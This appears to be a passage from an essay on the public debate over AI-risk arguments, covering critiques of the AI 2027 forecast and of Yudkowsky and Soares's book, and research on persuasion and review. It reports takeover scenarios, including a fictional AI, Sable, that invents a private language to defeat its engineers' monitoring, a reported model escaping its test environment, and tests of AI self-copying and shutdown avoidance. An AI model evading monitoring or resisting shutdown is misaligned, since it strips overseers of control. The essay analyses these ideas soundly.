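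The authors also rejected titotal's advice not to base decisions on such a weak model. People deciding whether to go to law school, for example, make some assumption about when AI will transform work, and the authors think a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is plausible if readers know how much of the model is intuition. Lifland conceded that some might not have known, but hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer, partly because people outside the authors' intellectual circle might then dismiss the forecast as useless.

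The group released a new model in December 2025 and revised it in mid-2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, and people disagree strongly about faster-than-exponential growth. These weaknesses are close to titotal's main objections. The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

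The new method is simpler but still depends heavily on judgment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, puts current uplift at 2 and assumes that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. Coding is fully automated at an uplift of about 20, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If current uplift is instead 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, full automation would take nearly nine doublings, or 44 months.

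The authors also compared their story with actual events and estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace they had described. Their largest quantitative error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion. They had also expected China to consolidate its AI companies by mid-2026, which apparently hadn't happened.

### A delay that was partly imaginary

After the December model came out, the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity," and several other outlets ran similar stories. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that the Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror implied the forecasters had been confident about 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Mirror also compared the most likely year from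 the old forecast with a different kind of estimate from the new model, and attributed results based on Lifland's assumptions to Kokotajlo.

The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to 2027, 15 percent to 2028 and 10 percent to each of the next several years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 percent. A reporter who compared last year's most likely year with this year's median would announce a three-year delay even if the forecast hadn't changed.

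The newspapers were right that the authors' forecasts had moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035. The authors admit that they hadn't displayed their old medians prominently, and the name AI 2027 probably added to the confusion.

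None of this coverage would have helped a reader judge the model. The best criticism of AI 2027 was very good, but people who relied on newspapers mostly read garbled accounts of its results.

### The argument of the book

Kraus (2025) clearly summarizes Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, and no law of physics prevents it. They train modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than designing it line by line, and nobody can read those numbers to predict what it will do. Training a system to succeed also trains it to act as if it wants things, much as a chess program acts as if it wants to protect its queen.

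Yudkowsky and Soares argue that these wants won't be the ones the developers intended. Evolution favored humans who sought out energy-rich food, but it did so by giving them a taste for sweetness. Humans later invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might acquire a mixture of drives that produces helpful behavior in training. Once it is much smarter, it could satisfy those drives in ways that have nothing to do with people. In their view, it would probably kill everyone as a side effect of using the planet for something else, and humanity would lose any fight to prevent this.

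Unlike the paperclip story, this argument doesn't need a badly worded instruction, so it is no answer that modern chatbots understand what people mean.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They want an international treaty to prevent it, which would include monitoring any group of more than eight of 2024's most advanced AI chips.

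### Whether the danger depends on a sudden jump

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can't learn from failures here as they usually do, because the first failure of a system strong enough to take over would also be the last. In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, Collier objects, as Garfinkel did to Bostrom's argument, that people can learn from weaker systems first if AI improves gradually. Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, was surprised that the book hardly defends the idea of a sudden jump.

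Yudkowsky replied that the argument doesn't need one, as did Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Harms pointed out that we may learn something from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, but we don't gain experience with an AI that could succeed.

Collier replied in the comments on Harms's post and conceded that the review had been wrong to tie the book to the most extreme version of an intelligence explosion. But Collier still thought the argument needed a large break between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors, and cited the book's story about an AI called Sable. According to Collier, Sable realizes overnight, for the first time, that it wants new skills, and develops a private language for its thoughts.

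Another reader quoted the book to show that earlier AIs had already had similar thoughts, and that Sable's engineers had built it to reason without human language. Someone else pointed out that the objection still held after these corrections, because Sable develops a new way of thinking that defeats the engineers' monitoring tools. The two sides now agreed on much of what is in the book, but not on whether it is convincing.

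Harms is right that no test on a weaker system can fully replace the real one. But the value of earlier tests depends on how similar the systems are, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't show that the differences will be too large. Kraus makes the same objection. Researchers can study part of this question now by checking how often a safety method that works on one generation of AI fails on the next.

### Evolution, evidence and the odds of winning

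The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, argued in a widely read post on X that evolution is a good way to explain AI training to a beginner but a bad guide to how hard alignment is. Developers can choose what to reward, test a system in many situations and correct it, which evolution could not do. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had earlier suggested animal breeding as a better comparison. If people carefully bred an animal for friendliness, it would probably become friendly, at least until it was far more intelligent than its breeders.

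Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book's argument works without the analogy to evolution. He argued that training for success tends to produce a mixture of internal drives, that today's systems show signs of this, and that developers mostly patch the symptoms. The book gives the example of chatbots that developers had trained in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but that users in 2024 could still get around by asking in Portuguese. The example shows that a fix can be shallower than it looks, but not that developers will keep failing, since they can also train a system in Portuguese.

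Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers too little evidence for the claim in its title. They think AI's failures so far look human rather than alien, and that developers have made successive models safer by correcting mistakes. They run a company that critics accuse of hastening the danger, which gives them an interest in the answer but doesn't make their objection wrong.

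Collier also objects to a specific piece of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we should expect AI to have strange goals because developers grow it rather than design it. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that people would design AI by hand. If he would have expected strange goals either way, the way companies build AI can't be strong evidence for them. Defenders reply that the new facts don't undermine the old conclusion. That may be true, but then those facts shouldn't make readers much more confident in it.

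Critics also doubt that a hostile AI would win. Kraus noted that other AIs could monitor it and laboratories could tighten their security. Collier spoke to biologists who doubted that an AI could invent the story's weapons without many slow experiments. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that the takeover requires a long series of unlikely successes. The blogger Zvi, who admired the book, answered in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the AI would try many plans and keep others in reserve.

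The arithmetic partly supports each of them. A plan with five steps, each with an even chance of working, succeeds about 3 percent of the time. Ten such plans, if independent, give a 27 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But the plans wouldn't be independent, since the first failed attempt would alert people to the danger.

### How certain the authors needed to be

Several of the best critics agreed that AI might kill everyone. Collier would have accepted a book arguing that the chance of this was unacceptably high. MacAskill has put the risk of an AI takeover at 1 to 10 percent, and would respond with many smaller measures. Another reviewer estimated a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone. Harms replied that the book argues for the claim itself, not for a particular level of confidence in it.

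This reply is only partly satisfactory, because the book's title says that everyone dies. Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false*, separates the questions of whether the book's arguments are sound, whether its title is true, and whether governments should adopt its policy. A critic can reject the arguments and still support a ban, because a modest chance of extinction might justify one. But Kendiukhov also thinks the title would remain true even if more than 95 percent of the book's specific arguments were wrong, which makes it hard to see what criticism could count against the title.

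MacAskill and Bensinger had a particularly confused argument about policy. MacAskill had called the book's proposal extremely unlikely and a distraction from other measures. Bensinger took this to mean that MacAskill thought governments should let companies race ahead and opposed monitoring AI chips. MacAskill denied both. Bensinger linked to the denial at the top of his post and apologized in case he had misunderstood, though he still thought the original review would mislead people.

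MIRI's critics made mistakes of this kind too. Someone defending MacAskill described the book's proposal as a ban on owning more than eight chips. Bensinger pointed out that eight was a possible threshold for monitoring, not for a ban.

### Reviews of the prose and the authors

Other reviewers said more about Yudkowsky and Soares's writing style. Transformer's *Book Review* considered the book's style a bigger problem than its content, calling it "unbearably smug and self-satisfied." The review also asked why an AI with strange goals would exterminate people when people keep monkeys around. A reader replied that more than half of primate species are endangered, and that the book's online supplement discusses a similar objection about horses.

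The anonymous *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on a discussion forum lists common questions that the book barely addresses, such as why training that makes today's chatbots fairly well behaved would stop working on better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss many objections in the supplement, but people who have only the printed book don't see those answers.

| Reviewer | Main complaint | Mostly about |
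|---|---|---|
| Collier | The case needs a sudden jump but doesn't defend one | The argument |
| Kraus | Three open questions remain unsettled | The argument |
| MacAskill | Evolution is a poor guide, and the policy is a distraction | The argument and the policy |
| Barnett and colleagues | The book offers stories instead of evidence | The argument |
| *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | The authors assert their main claim and skip objections | The argument |
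| Transformer | The prose is smug and hard to read | The style |
| John Pressman, a blogger | Serious people don't open with parables | The style, though he also thinks alignment is easier |

Complaints about the book's style may help predict whether it will persuade anyone, but they have no bearing on whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Some supporters also failed to address that question. One compared the reviewers to scientists who quibble about the speed of an approaching asteroid, but this comparison assumes the danger is real, which many of the reviewers disputed.

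### Why one debate produced corrections

Greater openness may not explain why AI 2027 got better criticism than If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. AI 2027's authors published their code, paid people who found errors and checked a hostile critique before it appeared. But Yudkowsky and Soares also published a long supplement that answered objections, and their colleagues argued with reviewers in public for weeks.

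A better explanation is that some claims are easier to check than others. Everyone could agree that a multiplier of 0.6 was impossible, and a corrected formula gave a definite new date, but no one can calculate how much a future superintelligence will resemble its predecessors.

The same pattern appears within each debate. AI 2027 was equally open about the bug and the faster-than-exponential curve, but it fixed the bug and gave the curve more weight. In the book debate, Collier conceded a point about what its authors had claimed, which anyone could look up, but not the point about gradual progress. Openness probably helped people find and admit errors, but it didn't settle questions that had no agreed test.

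Publicity, too, is only a partial explanation. It led titotal to read the code, but titotal already wrote on forums that the AI 2027 authors used, and corresponded with them. Collier, MacAskill and Harms also knew this community and its arguments well. Although the two releases reached a very large audience, much of the best criticism came from people who could have found the same arguments on those forums.

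### Party politics and campaign money

Popularization can also put off people who never examine the argument. MacAskill describes trying to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The person took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI development, thought that was foolish, and didn't want to hear more. MacAskill suspects that an earlier *Time* article by Yudkowsky was largely responsible.

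Concern about AI had not split by party before the 2026 campaign. In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But the question also covered worries about jobs and privacy, so the results can't show whether the parties agreed about the risk of extinction.

Both sides then put money into the campaign. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. An allied group ran ads attacking Bores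 for his past work at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities. One race isn't enough to judge the effect of all the money, but voters couldn't learn from those ads whether advanced AI is dangerous.

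## Ways of releasing and framing an alignment argument

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Anyone with a new argument about it has to decide who sees the argument first, what to publish with it and how to word it. A vivid story about one disaster may work well if the main aim is to persuade the public, but an author who wants to find out whether the argument is wrong needs to set out its assumptions, which are duller to read but give critics something to test. Most experiments on wording measure only persuasion. The evidence on attracting rigorous criticism comes mainly from prizes and from attempts to get opponents to work together.

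### Paying for criticism

In September 2022 GiveWell, which recommends charities according to how much good they do per dollar, offered prizes for criticism of its calculations. Its Change Our Mind Contest drew 49 entries containing 100 separate suggestions. GiveWell paid about $100,000 for them, including $20,000 to each of two winners and $500 to anyone whose proposed change could make a material difference.

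One winning entry examined the estimate for a water chlorination program, and GiveWell expected to change it by roughly 5 to 10 percent. The other winner, Noah Haber, showed how ignoring uncertainty can direct money to the wrong programs. Suppose ten charities are equally good, but an evaluator can measure five of them precisely and may be wrong by half in either direction about the rest. The highest estimate will almost certainly be for one of the hard-to-measure charities, and it will be too high. Similarly, people who mostly hear the most alarming of many rough estimates of a danger are likely to hear estimates that are too high.

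GiveWell didn't expect the contest entries to change which charities it recommended. It expected a larger correction from an earlier critique. In July 2022, before the contest, three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that the benefits of deworming children probably fade over time. GiveWell thought this would lower its estimate by 10 to 30 percent, and that the lower estimate would have influenced $2 million to $8 million in funding. It later awarded the institute $20,000. The researchers needed GiveWell's published calculations to write the critique, and they wrote it without the promise of a prize.

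Although GiveWell had published its calculations, some entrants proposed changes close to what it was already doing, because the relevant step was in a separate spreadsheet or had an unclear label. GiveWell also took up some of the criticism after the contest. EA Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest* lists a later response to an entry on iron fortification and a plan for handling uncertainty.

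Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, tried the same thing with a much less tractable subject. In March 2023 it invited essays that could change its views on when AI would transform the world and how dangerous this would be. It set aside $225,000 for six winners (Open Philanthropy, 2023) and received 135 entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). One top prize went to an argument that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years. Another went to an argument that human evolution provides no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment. More than two years later, critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attacked the book's use of evolution.

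Most winners were more skeptical of the danger than Open Philanthropy was, so a reader asked whether it was now less worried. Schukraft replied on the forum version of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton."

Perhaps the essays weren't strong enough, or perhaps the judges were reluctant to abandon views their employer had based its grants on. But GiveWell's critics also had an easier job, because they could point to a particular cell in a spreadsheet. The $500 awards for errors in AI 2027 worked for the same reason. Schukraft adds that the judges rewarded some essays for clearly stating a conclusion the judges rejected, so winning a prize doesn't imply that an essay persuaded them.

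Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000, more than any contest prize, to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament that it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. In both cases, then, the sponsor gave at least as much to a team that had done its work without entering the contest as to any entrant. Two contests can't establish a rule, but they suggest that authors should consider rewarding good criticism after it appears, when they can see what it is worth. (The institute wasn't a complete outsider, since Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million in grants for its future research.)

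### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

In that 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, was 0.38 percent. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't understood the argument, and others that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. If either group of readers was right, a long and serious conversation should have brought the two sides closer.

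In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute arranged an adversarial collaboration, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. The skeptics first read essays making the case for concern. Over eight weeks, the participants argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

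| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
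| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse to a tiny population or economy for at least a million years. This definition is strict, but the groups also disagreed widely about whether AI would kill most people.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited governments and the public taking the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4, and one of these three went from 60 to 30 percent partly for this reason. The lower forecasts may therefore not only reflect the skeptics' criticism. Publicity can lower a proponent's estimate of a danger by making a response more likely, even if it doesn't improve the criticism.

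The two sides could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps.

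There were few participants, and Rosenberg and colleagues had chosen them for disagreeing strongly and being good to work with. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested some of the concerned participants. We can't infer from the result how a typical AI researcher would react to the same arguments. But it is discouraging for anyone who hopes that patiently explaining an alignment argument will be enough to convince good critics.

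Other adversarial collaborations have collected new data. For example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies of 6,181 Americans that tested three hypotheses about political ideology and willingness to change beliefs in response to evidence. Nobody can run such a study on superintelligence, so participants in the AI collaboration looked for earlier events that might settle part of the disagreement.

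### Saying what would change one's mind

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of catastrophe. Most would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive answer would worry the skeptics, and a negative one would reassure the concerned participants. But on average, learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points (about 5 percent).

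Anyone making an alignment argument can publish predictions of this kind. Suppose a proponent puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a reassuring discovery that would lower it to 6.2 percent. If the discovery doesn't come, the estimate has to rise to 29.7 percent, because the two possibilities must average out to the starting figure:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

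A proponent who would become more worried after a bad result but no less worried after a good one breaks this rule. Proponents who publish the numbers in advance let critics check whether they follow it.

Critics can also reuse material from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose *adversarial-collab* provides the analysis code and the participants' forecasts under aliases.

The skeptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory. If other skeptics are similar, a new experiment on a real system should attract more useful replies than another thought experiment. Field also found in his survey that AI experts cluster into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. An author who begins with what a superintelligent agent would want has already assumed that AI will be an agent, which is the step that people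 who see AI as a tool are most likely to dispute.

### What moves the public

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Participants saw the messages four at a time and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. This method only ranks the messages against one another, so the ones about existential risk might still have moved some people.

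Trippenbach and colleagues, who include staff of a campaigning foundation, conclude that campaigners should mobilize people around everyday concerns to create demand for policies that also reduce larger risks. This may be good politics, but critics would probably respond to the everyday concerns instead of the alignment argument. For example, an economist who refutes a forecast about unemployment hasn't tested whether a superintelligence would seek power. If the campaigners then return to warning about extinction, critics can reasonably accuse them of the "justification drift" that Garfinkel warned about.

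The consultancy Engagious tested a way of covering both subjects in one message. For its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), focus groups reacted to messages about AI as they heard them. The most effective story began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. Engagious reports that this story worked with men and women on both the left and the right. Focus groups are a weak basis for estimating how the country would react, but the order at least puts a documented incident, which critics can investigate, before the speculation.

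*Lost Before Translation* (2026) summarizes earlier research by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman that may explain these results. They found that a message is more persuasive when it appeals to something that readily comes to mind and seems relevant to the issue, and that repetition alone matters less. A message about jobs meets both conditions better than one about extinction, though a message can meet both and still be a bad argument.

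Warnings about catastrophe change some opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterward, the readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they worried more about humans losing control, which is the central claim of the alignment argument. Lower confidence in testing could be a problem for an author who hopes tests will settle the dispute.

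Another 718 people read neutral articles that described AI either in human terms, such as saying it "thinks," or in more mechanical ones. The wording made little difference to their opinions. An author can probably avoid saying that an AI "wants" something without losing many readers, which would give critics one less distraction.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimated chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

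Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. After about an hour, newcomers' confidence in their estimates had also risen the most, which fits Collins and Evans's idea that people farther from the work are more certain about it. However, there was no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares was reporting on his own talk. Two experts are far too few to show that the counterarguments persuaded people who knew the subject.

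### Admitting objections and doubt

Meta-analyses by Mike Allen in 1991 and Daniel O'Keefe in 1999 found that messages that raise and refute objections are somewhat more persuasive than one-sided messages, which mention no objections. O'Keefe also found that messages that mention objections without answering them are slightly less persuasive than one-sided ones.

AI Impacts' polls in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* fit this pattern. In an early round, participants read an argument for AI risk with counterarguments listed below it. Afterward, 21 people lowered their estimate of the danger, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. In the main round, with about 500 people and no counterarguments, 20 percent raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them. The polls were informal, and the answers were noisy. People rated a dummy argument, that AI might contribute substantially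 to music production, as more compelling than most of the real ones.

Here the author's two aims conflict. Disclosing an objection that the author can't answer will probably reduce public support somewhat, but critics need to know about that objection most. It shows them where the argument is weakest and saves them from spending months rediscovering the problem.

Admitting uncertainty seems to do less harm. In five studies, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* found little sign that numerical ranges backfire. Trust fell slightly overall, most clearly when the uncertainty was stated explicitly in words. But those studies used measurable facts, unlike the chance of an AI catastrophe.

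Studies of forecasts and risks are closer to the AI case, and their results are mixed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths than after seeing a single number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews research on environmental health risks in which 25 to 49 percent of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took it as a sign of the opposite.

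A range can also give a critic much more information than a single probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others, so the share of sides with a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. A forecaster who says "about 40 percent" hides the fact that the gap between those figures comes entirely from three sides nobody has examined. With the range, a critic knows that examining any of those sides would help. Similarly, an author could say which parts of an alignment argument have evidence behind them and which nobody has checked.

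### Weak arguments and political routes

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire found that people could be "inoculated" against persuasion. He tested this on beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People who first read a weak attack on the belief, together with a refutation, better resisted a strong attack later. Researchers have since found similar effects on many topics.

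A plain warning may also help people resist persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before an AI tried to change their opinion over at least three exchanges, while a control group read none. As the title indicates, the warning offered some protection. Such a warning could make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

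If inoculation works on alignment arguments, a careless popular version could cause long-term resistance to better ones. For example, someone who has read about a paperclip disaster, and then a convincing explanation of why chatbots don't take instructions so literally, may be less open to a better argument about goals that arise in training. However, inoculation experiments present the weak argument together with its refutation. Many people who read a weak argument in a newspaper will never see it refuted, and may believe it. To find out how often a weak argument makes people resist a stronger one, experiments on AI messages would have to follow the same people through a weak argument, a rebuttal and a stronger argument.

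How people first hear of a risk can also do damage. In a 2013 essay in *Science*, Kahan compared two vaccines to show why some sensitive subjects become polarized and others don't. Both vaccines protect against sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer.

American health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991. States added it to their school requirements mostly through routine administrative procedures, parents heard about it from doctors, and about nine in ten children got it. The HPV vaccine arrived in 2006, at first only for girls and women. Its manufacturer, Merck, lobbied state legislatures to require it for schoolgirls, so many parents first heard about it through a political fight over sex, parental rights and drug companies. Several years later, only about a third of teenage girls had received all the doses.

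Kahan blamed the way the HPV vaccine was introduced to the public more than the vaccine itself. The comparison with the hepatitis B vaccine is imperfect, because parents may feel differently about vaccinating a baby and a 12-year-old, and hepatitis B also spreads in ways other than sex. The damage wasn't permanent, since by the early 2020s about three-quarters of American teenagers had received at least one dose of the HPV vaccine.

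An experiment by Kahan and colleagues supports part of the explanation. They gave about 1,500 Americans arguments for and against the HPV vaccine and attributed them to fictional experts with recognizable values. People divided more sharply when the expert who seemed to share their values took the side they expected, and less sharply when the experts' positions were reversed. An author who wants to avoid polarization over AI could therefore publish first with colleagues from different political camps, or through an engineering body. But the experiment measured acceptance of a well-tested product, and publishing an alignment argument quietly might reduce useful criticism as well as hostile criticism.

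### Speed or review

The case for releasing an alignment argument quickly is that a correct warning is useless if it comes too late. But a public mistake can make the next warning easier to ignore, and authors find it harder to withdraw a claim after building a campaign on it. Even for an extinction risk, the stakes don't always favor speed, because a mistake that discredits the warning can also reduce the chance of preventing the catastrophe.

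Suppose the danger is real, and waiting six months for review would lower the chance of preventing it by 5 percentage points. Suppose also that publishing without review would lower that chance by 3 points on average, because governments might stop listening after someone found an error. Publishing now is then better. If the danger is decades away, waiting might lower the chance by only 1 point, and review is better. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both losses equally. A false alarm would also do harm, which slightly favors waiting.

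Some reviews are fairly quick. GiveWell named winners about three months after announcing its contest, and Open Philanthropy took about six. The AI skeptics and their opponents talked for two months, though the institute didn't publish its report until March 2024.

The harm from a delay also depends on the claim under review. An author who overestimates how near a danger is will overestimate the harm from delaying publication to check the claim. When AI 2027 appeared, its simpler model put the median date for a superhuman coder 28 months away, so a six-month review would have used up about a fifth of that time. After critics had corrected the model, the median date was 55 months from the original release, and the same review would have used up about a ninth.

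Few new alignment arguments are the public's first warning. Price notes that by November 2023 the possibility of an AI catastrophe had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. An author with a better version of a familiar argument therefore loses little by waiting a few months for critics. An author who discovers that a particular system is about to become dangerous has a much stronger reason to hurry, and can tell the developer and the government at once while outside specialists check the evidence for a public statement.

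For less urgent claims, the author can send the argument, data and code to named opponents and set a publication date in advance. A fixed date would give critics time to find mistakes without letting them delay the warning indefinitely. The author could publish the best objections alongside the argument; readers of Sagan's Parade article could not see specialists' objections to the draft. The author could also pay for a test that opponents have helped design, as advocates of low-carbohydrate diets did.
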